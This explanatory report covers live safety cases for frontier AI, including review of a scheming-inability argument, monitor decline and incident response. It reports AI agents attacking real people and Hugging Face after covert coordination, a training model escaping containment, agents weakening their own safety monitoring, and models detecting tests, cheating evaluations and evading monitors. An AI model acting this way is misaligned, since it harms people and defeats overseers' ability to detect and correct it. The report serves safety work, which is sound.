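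The top claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues divide the permitted risk by cause:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes
- 1 in 40,000 for scheming, meaning that the agent secretly pursues a goal that RobotCorp does not share

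The scheming share has to cover both harmful product code and direct attacks on RobotCorp's own systems, but the draft assigns all of it to product code. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet decided how to divide this share, and they list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open defeater.

The argument about code review applies to one configuration, defined by the model version, the surrounding software and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code, not merge it into the product, until the agent passes a new evaluation. This restriction is similar to the switch to read-only access in a conditional certificate. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has schemed, it suspends the agent and withdraws all code the agent has contributed since the last verified version.

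The example has both an expiry date and live triggers because they protect against different failures. A trigger works only if somebody notices the event. If Google DeepMind announced a new model on day 10, RobotCorp would withdraw merge rights that day, whereas a three-month expiry date alone would let the agent continue for another 80 days. If the model changed on day 10 without a new version label, the trigger would never fire, but the expiry date would stop the agent after 80 more days. The date has this advantage only if renewal requires fresh tests, because signing the same document again every three months doesn't show whether anything has changed.

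The capability buffer in Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch combines the two in a single limit, which is tied more closely to the cause of the danger than a calendar date is.

A short approval window can make a risk look smaller than it is. A chance of harm of 1 in 10,000 every three months is about 1 in 2,500 a year if RobotCorp keeps renewing. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is also far too low to demonstrate from experience, since the zero-failure bound would require 30,000 three-month periods without harm. Code already inside the robots also stays there after the approval expires. Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole lifetime of the products, and they rely on audits, recalls and physical limits in the robots to deal with code that the agent wrote before its approval lapsed.

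Most of this is still a plan. Barrett and colleagues mark nearly all the evidence for the new controls "to be gathered", including the records of repeated evaluations after updates. During the 12-week exercise they concluded that they could not yet make the case for deployment, so they asked instead whether RobotCorp should pay for the controls and the missing evidence. This was a good outcome for such an exercise, but it means nobody has seen the three-month window expire.

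### Covering the whole life of the system

The misuse case and RobotCorp's case both begin with a finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this is too late. They say that a safety case in established safety engineering starts with the earliest design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument. But developers of frontier AI, they say, tend to argue that a model is safe to release because tests of the finished model found nothing wrong.

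Their own example is an argument that a model will not have a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. For each hazard, the argument has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor its use. At each stage, someone has to record what risk remains and who accepts it.

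Feakins and colleagues list the misuse case among those that neglect development, which is partly right. Clymer and colleagues discuss what happens after release at length, but they mention filtering the training data only as an alternative to the safeguards they evaluate. Filtering could also strengthen their own argument. If the model had never learned the dangerous material, $p_{\text{unguarded}}$ would be lower, and a universal jailbreak would do less damage during the month the developer took to respond. The criticism applies less well to the debate sketch, because its main evidence concerns how the developer trains the model.

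There is also a practical reason to connect the stages. If the red team gets through again a week after every patch, the developer may have to change how it trains the next model. A case that begins at release contains no claims about training that the new evidence could change.

The example gives much less detail on how any of this would update. Feakins and colleagues draw the supporting evidence from published research on many systems rather than the history of a single system, and they give no thresholds or intervals for reviewing it.

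A company that rents a model from a provider would struggle to write a through-life safety argument because it has no access to the provider's development records. Barrett and colleagues had this problem when they tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming, which covered use inside Google but not use by customers. They recommend that providers supply a safety case for the model as a component. It would state the conditions of use, the model's known failure modes, and test results for an identified configuration, so that customers could tell which results a new version had put in doubt. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries already provide documents of this kind.

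### What developers have tried

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a trial of a safety case that it updates with live data from a deployed frontier model. The closest existing practice is periodic reporting. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which covers a small number of catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to publish one every three to six months.

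| Approach | What updates | How often | Who decides | Tried on a real deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse case (Clymer and colleagues) | The time needed to get past the safeguards, the risk estimate and the safeguards | Continuous testing, daily patches, correction within a month | The developer | No |
| Debate sketch (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) | The model itself | After every $k$ actions | The training process, under rules the developer sets | No |
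| RobotCorp (Barrett and colleagues) | Evaluation results and merge rights | At every change of configuration, with a three-month limit | RobotCorp | No, the company is fictional |
| Through-life argument (Feakins and colleagues) | Evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring | Throughout the system's life, with no set interval | Whoever is responsible for accepting the risk | No |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A published assessment of risk | Every three to six months | Anthropic | Yes, but as periodic reports and not as a live safety case |

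Some of the components are already in use. According to its *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for relevant models in May 2025 and has worked to improve them since. But there is no published link from such work to individual claims, with a rule for what happens when a claim fails. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for such a link in principle, since it says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the commitment but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has failed to make a needed update.

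Part of the delay may be technical. Lee and colleagues expect live evidence from frontier systems to arrive faster than people can assess it, and point out that developers have no common standards for managing it or for revising arguments automatically. They also call for agreement on trusted data pipelines, so that reviewers can rely on the readings that reach the safety case. But developers could start on the misuse case with little of this infrastructure. A developer with a red team and a bounty programme could publish the testers' curves each month, along with the names of the experts who chose the other inputs and the date they last reconsidered those inputs.

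## How an argument becomes unsound without raising an alarm

A developer could revise its safety case every month and still end up with an argument that no longer supports its conclusion. The software responds to failed checks and crossed thresholds, and people respond to the problems they notice. But a premise can stop being true, a monitor can get worse, or a system can change beyond what anyone assessed, all without triggering a check.

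In one case, AISI rightly lost confidence and recorded the loss, although only after an incident. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most evaluations about two months later.

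In an unrecorded loss, the evidence weakens just as much, but the stated confidence stays the same or even rises.

### Premises that the developer is working to make false

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues, who wrote it, did not try to show that the model had good goals. They argued that it lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. In simplified form, the argument is

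$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

Here $H$ is severe harm, $S$ is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and $A$ is basic situational awareness, roughly a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. The evidence that the model lacked $S$ or $A$ was that it did poorly on tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and for listing some possible defeaters. They couldn't tell whether the case had supported a release decision or was only research, and judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision.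 They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

DeepMind expected the case to hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers' fundamental concern was that the developer would spend this period trying to add the abilities the case assumed the model lacked. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception requires understanding what other people believe, which also helps a chatbot. A premise like "the model cannot plan well enough" therefore becomes false when the developer's efforts succeed.

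The argument requires only that a system lack situational awareness or lack stealth. If a successor gained situational awareness but still lacked stealth, the conclusion would still follow, and a tool that colours claims could keep the top claim green, even though only one reason would still support it. Suppose people are 95% confident that each ability is absent, and the abilities are independent. The chance that both are present is then 0.25%. Once one is known to be present, the chance is 5%, twenty times as high. The abilities are probably not independent, since better general reasoning would improve both. The software should therefore also report how many independent reasons still support the claim.

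A vague scope has a similar effect, because nobody can tell when a deployment has gone beyond it. The top claim of DeepMind's case was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text mostly discussed harm from scheming. DeepMind said the case applied to internal deployment, but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant within DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If a team working on Android started to use the model, no condition in the case would clearly be false.

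The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a software error that sent out unintended orders for 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both events were accidents that involved no concealment, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do great damage, so a scheming model might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

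The reviewers recommend that a case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and that developers tie its validity to the model version, the deployment and measured capabilities. A developer could add a simple check by comparing every premise of the form "the model cannot do this" with its plans for the next model. If the training team aims to improve long-term planning, the safety team knows before training starts which claim is likely to fail. Reviews also need to be fast, because a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have used up most of the four months for which DeepMind expected the case to cover successor models.

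### Monitors that go quiet

Arguments about AI agents often rely on a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts), or both. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and other sources to assess how AI oversight was likely to change.

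By December, AISI had found in tests that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can't check reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

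In another test, researchers told models to try to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the version tested had its safeguards switched off and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a company that measured its monitor's recall on an older model has good reason to measure it again.

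OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, helps to explain the trend by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

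Eight months earlier, in March, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which presented low control as reassuring. A safety case that cited this finding would have needed review by November, even if every automatic check still passed. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases. A weak premise can also affect other results. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the safety document for GPT-6 Astra, argues that the model's lower monitorability scores invalidate some of the document's other key results.

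Repeating the tests may not restore confidence. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. A passed test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model behaves differently there. More realistic data and tool responses make a test harder to recognise. Asking the model isn't a reliable alternative, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on evaluation tasks tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

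### Why silence raises the computed confidence

Software that receives only alarms treats a missed violation as a safe run. Suppose that it counts each run without an alarm as a success and calculates belief with the formula from subjective logic, using the usual prior weight of 2. The table shows an invented agent after three batches of 1,000 runs, with no false alarms:

| Batch | Violations | Monitor recall | Alarms | Missed violations | Computed belief |
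|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 | 0.989 |
| New model, equally safe | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 0.995 |
| New model, less safe | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 | 0.992 |

The third batch has twice as many violations as the first and fourteen times as many missed ones, yet belief has gone up. Belief always rises wrongly in this way when the monitor's recall falls faster than the violation rate rises. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, and either change alone would reduce the number of alarms.

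Part of the remedy is to set the indicator to react to unusually few alarms as well as unusually many. If the old model's alarm rate still applied, the chance of three or fewer alarms in the second batch would be only about 2%, so the drop is worth investigating. This works less well in the third batch, where the extra violations partly offset the lower recall. At that rate, the chance of six or fewer alarms is about 21%, too high to seem suspicious.

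A company therefore also needs a separate claim about the monitor's recall, and this claim should lapse whenever the model changes. Until someone has measured recall on the new model, software should not count runs without an alarm as successes. If recall is measured at 30%, dividing the alarm rate by the recall gives violation rates of 1% and 2% for the last two batches, which reveals the deterioration. It is hard to get enough realistic violations from the new model to measure the monitor's recall, especially if the model recognises the test.

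Developers may be able to predict some of the decline. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every frontier developer to publish how the quality of a model's text prediction relates to what it can do without written reasoning. A developer knows the prediction quality before training ends, so it could use the relationship as an early indicator of its monitor's decline.

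Some of the decline may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models that had been deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been altered in this way. The results are encouraging, but a safety case would need evidence from the model it covers.

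### When the running system is larger than the assessed one

Every safety case has a system boundary, which separates what the developer is responsible for from the surroundings. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that if engineers draw the boundary too tightly, the argument leaves out some risks, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there, because engineers immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. Long says these are the problems studied in agent foundations, a field of theoretical research into what agents are and how they reason.

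An incident at OpenAI shows why it can be hard to define where an agent begins and ends. In July 2026, agents from its internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' runs were supposed to be independent, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether "the agent" in this incident was the model, a single running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group of communicating copies. The answer determines what engineers should fix and affects the statistics, because 1,000 runs that share information may be much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate ones.

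DeepMind's case has a less dramatic version of this problem. To understand what it covered, the reviewers made their own model of an AI system in use inside the company, with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors, the people who assign tasks and the people who review the results. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model. A model can learn a lot about its situation from instructions, retrieved documents and stored memories, so a deployed agent may have more situational awareness than the same model had in the tests.

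The boundary can move without anyone changing the model or its permissions. For the imaginary coding agent, each of these ordinary requests would leave all three conditions of its certificate true:

| Request | What changes | What becomes doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep notes in a file for next time." | The agent now has a memory that lasts between tasks. | Tests in which each task started from nothing |
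| "Read the other agent's notes first." | Two agents now influence each other. | Separate failure rates for each agent |
| "Fix this bug in the monitor." | The agent now changes one of its own safeguards. | The monitor's independence from the agent |

The third request even falls within the top claim, because the monitor is part of the company's internal code. In a real case that ABC News reported in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

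*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that hazards can arise from interactions between components even when no component has failed. So a company needs a list of approved connections between components as well as a list of healthy components, and it can regularly compare the approved connections with those in its logs. An unexpected connection, such as two agents writing to the same file, would reopen any claims that depend on the agents being separate. An agent should also have no way to edit its monitor, its permission software or the records that feed the safety case, even if an engineer asks it to.

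This remedy depends on the company recognising what counts as a connection. A note that one agent leaves for another in a code comment may look like any other comment. Long's warning about wide boundaries also applies, because the agent may read public documentation that the company can neither control nor fully check. The company can only treat this material as untrusted and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

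### Thresholds, targets and tired reviewers

People can weaken a safety argument even when all the software works as intended. Suppose the coding agent's monthly indicator for planted changes triggers an alarm that turns out to be harmless, and the team then raises the threshold from three misses in 40 to five in 40.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm if the safeguards miss 2% | Chance of an alarm if they miss 10% |
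|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 5% | 78% |
| 5 misses | 0.1% | 37% |

The change looks like an improvement because false alarms nearly disappear, but the company is now less than half as likely to notice in any one month that its safeguards have become five times worse. Teams also tend to reconsider a threshold only after it has caused trouble, so most changes make the indicators less sensitive. A scheduled review of every threshold, including those that have never raised an alarm, would correct some of this bias. The company can also keep calculating the old indicator in the background, as Denney and Pai did with their barrier. If the two versions start to give different results, someone should check why the original threshold was chosen.

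An indicator also loses its value when people treat it as a target. If managers judge reviewers by how many planted changes they catch, the reviewers will learn what planted changes look like. Their score may rise to 100% while they catch the same number or fewer of the agent's own harmful changes. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example if the engineers who plant the changes reuse a format that is easy to prepare.

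Training can also turn a monitor into a target. If a developer trains a model to avoid alarms, the model can learn to behave better or to produce reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. One of the models Bakker and Anwar studied had become harder to monitor in this way, and they designed their own training to work without a monitor. A company should therefore keep some indicators out of both training and staff appraisals, and change the planted examples often. If scores on these private indicators start to fall behind scores on the public ones, the public indicators have probably become targets.

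Too many false alarms can also make a safety argument unsound. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are violations, and its monitor has a recall of 90%. If the monitor also flags 2% of harmless actions, it will raise about 209 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Because more than 95% of the alarms are false, reviewers may stop giving them their full attention after a few weeks. If they dismiss one in three real alarms, the monitor and reviewers together stop only six of the ten violations, although the safety case still gives the monitor's recall as 90%.

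The reviewers of DeepMind's case include this alert fatigue among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight, along with time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The company can measure the effect by sending planted violations through the whole process and counting how many a person stops. It should use that combined figure in the argument, and reduce false alarms if the figure is too low.

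Dismissing alarms one at a time can also mislead careful people. Imagine twelve independent alarms, each with only a 10% chance of being real. Someone who looks at any one of them is right to think that it is probably false. But the chance that all twelve are false is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

so at least one is probably real. A record of dismissed alarms lets another person consider them together, which is difficult if the system deletes an alarm as soon as somebody closes it.

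### The Nimrod and the search for reassurance

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably come into contact with a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years to identify such hazards.

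Haddon-Cave found that the safety case for the Nimrod was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record didn't prove the aircraft was safe, but it took away their motive to look for the fault, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

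Dynamic safety cases could make such paperwork more convincing, because a screen of green claims updated a second ago looks recently checked in a way that a document from 2004 does not. If the original hazard analysis missed the hot duct, fresh data about the other hazards would not reveal it. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation that operates the system, and that people call them "risk cases" to keep their attention on what could go wrong.

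Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, traces part of the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will mostly look for signs that it is. Leveson suggests they try to show that it is unsafe instead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, similarly worries that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers in practice".

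Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case. They wrote three counter-cases (structured arguments against a safety case's conclusion), which challenged DeepMind's reliance on evaluations, on human oversight, and on tests of the product without evidence about the organisation behind it. Even a small team with little access found substantive problems, which suggests that the approach works, although it doesn't show how many problems they missed.

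A company could also keep a counter-case up to date alongside its safety case. One person would use the same operating data to make the best argument for suspending the system. If the alarm rate fell, for example, they would have to look for evidence that the monitor had become worse. The job should go to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, or the counter-case could become a formality too.

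### Finding losses that nobody recorded

A safety argument can become unsound without giving the customer any reason to lose confidence in it. If a provider secretly replaces a model and nothing reveals the change, the argument is unsound, but the customer's confidence was reasonable on the evidence it had. If the provider announces the replacement and the customer doesn't update its safety case, the customer has failed to record a loss of confidence it should have known about. The first problem calls for better detection, such as a fingerprint of the model, and the second calls for a better link between such announcements and the argument.

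Companies can look for the second kind by comparing two histories. One lists everything that could matter to the argument, such as model updates, new permissions, changed thresholds, dismissed alarms and published research on the model. The other lists the revisions to the safety case. Each event in the first should have a matching entry in the second, even if the entry only explains why confidence did not need to change. Suppose the coding agent had 30 such events in six months and the safety case has entries for 12 of them. Nobody can show that anyone considered the other 18, although they are not necessarily failures.

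Lee and colleagues propose a registry that would preserve approved versions of safety cases so that oversight bodies could trace changes. The registry would make it harder to rewrite the history after an accident. It would help less if it stored only the argument, because outsiders would also need the list of events to see which revisions were missing.

Engineers could test the safety case more actively by making a premise false on purpose, in a copy of the system where this can do no harm. They might give the agent a memory, lower the monitor's recall or move the date of the last security test back a year, without telling the people who maintain the argument. If those people and their software notice six of ten such changes within a week, the company has a rough estimate of how often they detect a false premise. The estimate covers only failures that the engineers thought to imitate, and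 ten trials is a small sample. Even so, without such a test, the company doesn't know whether they would detect any of these failures.

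## Who must act when the argument no longer holds

Detecting a false premise does little good unless someone has the authority to restrict the system. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment the company had meant to keep offline. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

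### From a failed claim to permission to resume

A complete response has five steps. A trigger signals that a claim may have failed, someone checks whether it has, the operator restricts the system in the meantime, engineers revise the argument, and an authorized person decides whether the system may resume. Software can handle the trigger and the restriction alone, because people can agree on both in advance. It can also help with the check by collecting logs and repeating tests. Revising the argument and deciding whether the system may resume require human judgement, because the failure may have revealed a flaw in the original reasoning.

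It isn't always best to verify first. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the extra harm to expect if a real violation continues while somebody checks, and $C$ the cost of stopping the system for a false alarm. Restricting the system before anyone has checked is better when

$$pL > (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose only one alarm in 20 is real, waiting costs $100,000 when the alarm is real, and an unnecessary stop costs $2,000. The expected cost of waiting is $5,000 and the expected cost of stopping is $1,900, so the company should stop the agent first, even though 19 of every 20 stops will be unnecessary. However, an agent that stopped 200 times a day would be useless, and somebody would soon disable the mechanism. Automatic stops therefore suit checks with few false alarms, such as a check on network connections. If a monitor only flags one code change as suspicious, software can hold back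 that change until a person has looked at it.

The stop also has to work when other things have failed. OpenAI has since described a central "Control Room" that halts the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the stop acts on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't each have to build one into their own program. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier models in research also stop producing output. This follows the same principle as a conditional certificate that treats an unknown reading as false.

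### A timeline for the coding agent

Suppose the company now runs its coding agent as a service for all its engineers, and the running copies together take 20 actions a minute. One Monday, a copy connects to an unlisted address through a gap in the network filter. The times below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14:00 | A copy of the agent makes the connection. | |
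| 14:01 | The check on network traffic fails. | Software |
| 14:02 | All copies stop, and their logs and unfinished work are saved. | Software |
| 14:20 | The connection turns out to be real and not a logging error. | Engineer on call |
| 16:00 | The safety case shows sub-claim 1 as failed and sub-claim 2 as doubtful. | Safety lead |
| Tuesday | The gap is closed, and a search for similar gaps begins. | Network engineers |
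| Thursday | A new escape test includes this route and others like it. | Separate test team |
| Friday | The revised argument supports read-only access. | Reviewer outside the product team |
| Friday of the next week | A new trial of the reviewers and the monitor supports full autonomy. | The same reviewer |

The agents take about 40 actions before they stop. They would have taken 400 if the company had waited for the engineer to confirm the problem, and about 3,400 if the delay had been as long as OpenAI's.

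Sub-claim 2 is in doubt because the original trial included no code copied from malicious pages, so the new trial has to include some. A network test that passes on Tuesday evening wouldn't be enough to restore full autonomy, because it would show only that the known gap was closed.

After stopping the agents, engineers also need to re-examine every change the agents have made since the last successful network test, because the gap may have been open since then. If the agents make 500 changes a week and the company tests the network weekly, engineers could have 500 changes to check. Daily tests would reduce that to about 70 and would also shorten the time before anyone notices a failure.

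Whoever decides whether the system can resume operating should not have a deadline that depends on that decision. The permission should also expire after a set period, such as RobotCorp's three-month window, in case the next failure does not trigger a response.

### What laws and company policies require

A company can choose its own timeline for an internal tool, but developers of frontier models have some outside obligations and have made public commitments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains Anthropic's own commitments.

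| Text | Event that prompts action | Deadline after the event | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Something seriously undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks. | A reasonable time, or before release if the developer changed the model on purpose | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly review of the framework; summary of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
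| Anthropic | A public model is significantly more capable, or an internal one significantly riskier, than those already analysed. | At release for a public model; 30 days for an internal one | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | The same as in the EU Code | None stated | Decision every six months on whether to update the report |

Under the EU Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI gives three examples of events that could require an update: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. It doesn't consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the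 Code. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case with expiry conditions. An engineer could attach a monitor to many such conditions, but the framework doesn't require this.

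SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. As passed in September 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies get the means to verify companies' claims about those practices.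 The state learns from an incident report that something went wrong, but the report doesn't have to identify which safety claims have failed. The 15-day limit for reporting incidents is also longer than the whole response in the coding-agent timeline.

Anthropic issues special reports when a model reaches, or is found to have reached, a new level of capability or risk. If the company weakened a safeguard while its models stayed the same, neither event in the table would have occurred, so no special report would be required. Anthropic does promise to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. It also promises to try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The public might still wait up to six months to hear about the change.

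The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers. Outside review is mandatory when a report covers models that have reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at other times.

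GovAI explains that Anthropic at first committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy no longer includes this commitment, but since April 2026 it has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The company argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

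These four texts require revisions at intervals and after certain events, but none requires a live safety argument. People at the company usually decide whether such an event has occurred.

### OpenAI's pause and the decision to end it

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its argument that training them was safe had relied on containment, and one assumption behind the containment had turned out to be false.

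During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be as good as a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. OpenAI is still developing a framework to turn these practices into rules.

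Extending safety cases to training is useful because both this incident and the attack on Hugging Face in July happened before any customer had access to the models involved. It also changes where live evidence comes from, since a model in training has no record of ordinary use. Its developer can instead continuously check whether the environment is still offline.

The pause followed much of the response sequence. OpenAI said that it would resume only after validating its fixes and running more adversarial tests, and that it would not continue training the model involved but planned a fresh run instead. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the strengthened environment and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed, as BNN Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was more demanding than a checklist because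 strong models carried out the attacks.

OpenAI itself set the conditions for resuming training, ran the tests and judged the results. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, too late for outsiders to use it to object to the restart. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

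OpenAI does have internal checks. In November, it said that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage of a model's development, with oversight from a safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board. It has also set deadlines for telling the public about misbehaving models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) gives these as six business days for a case that is ready to disclose, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise a decision without giving them a say in it.

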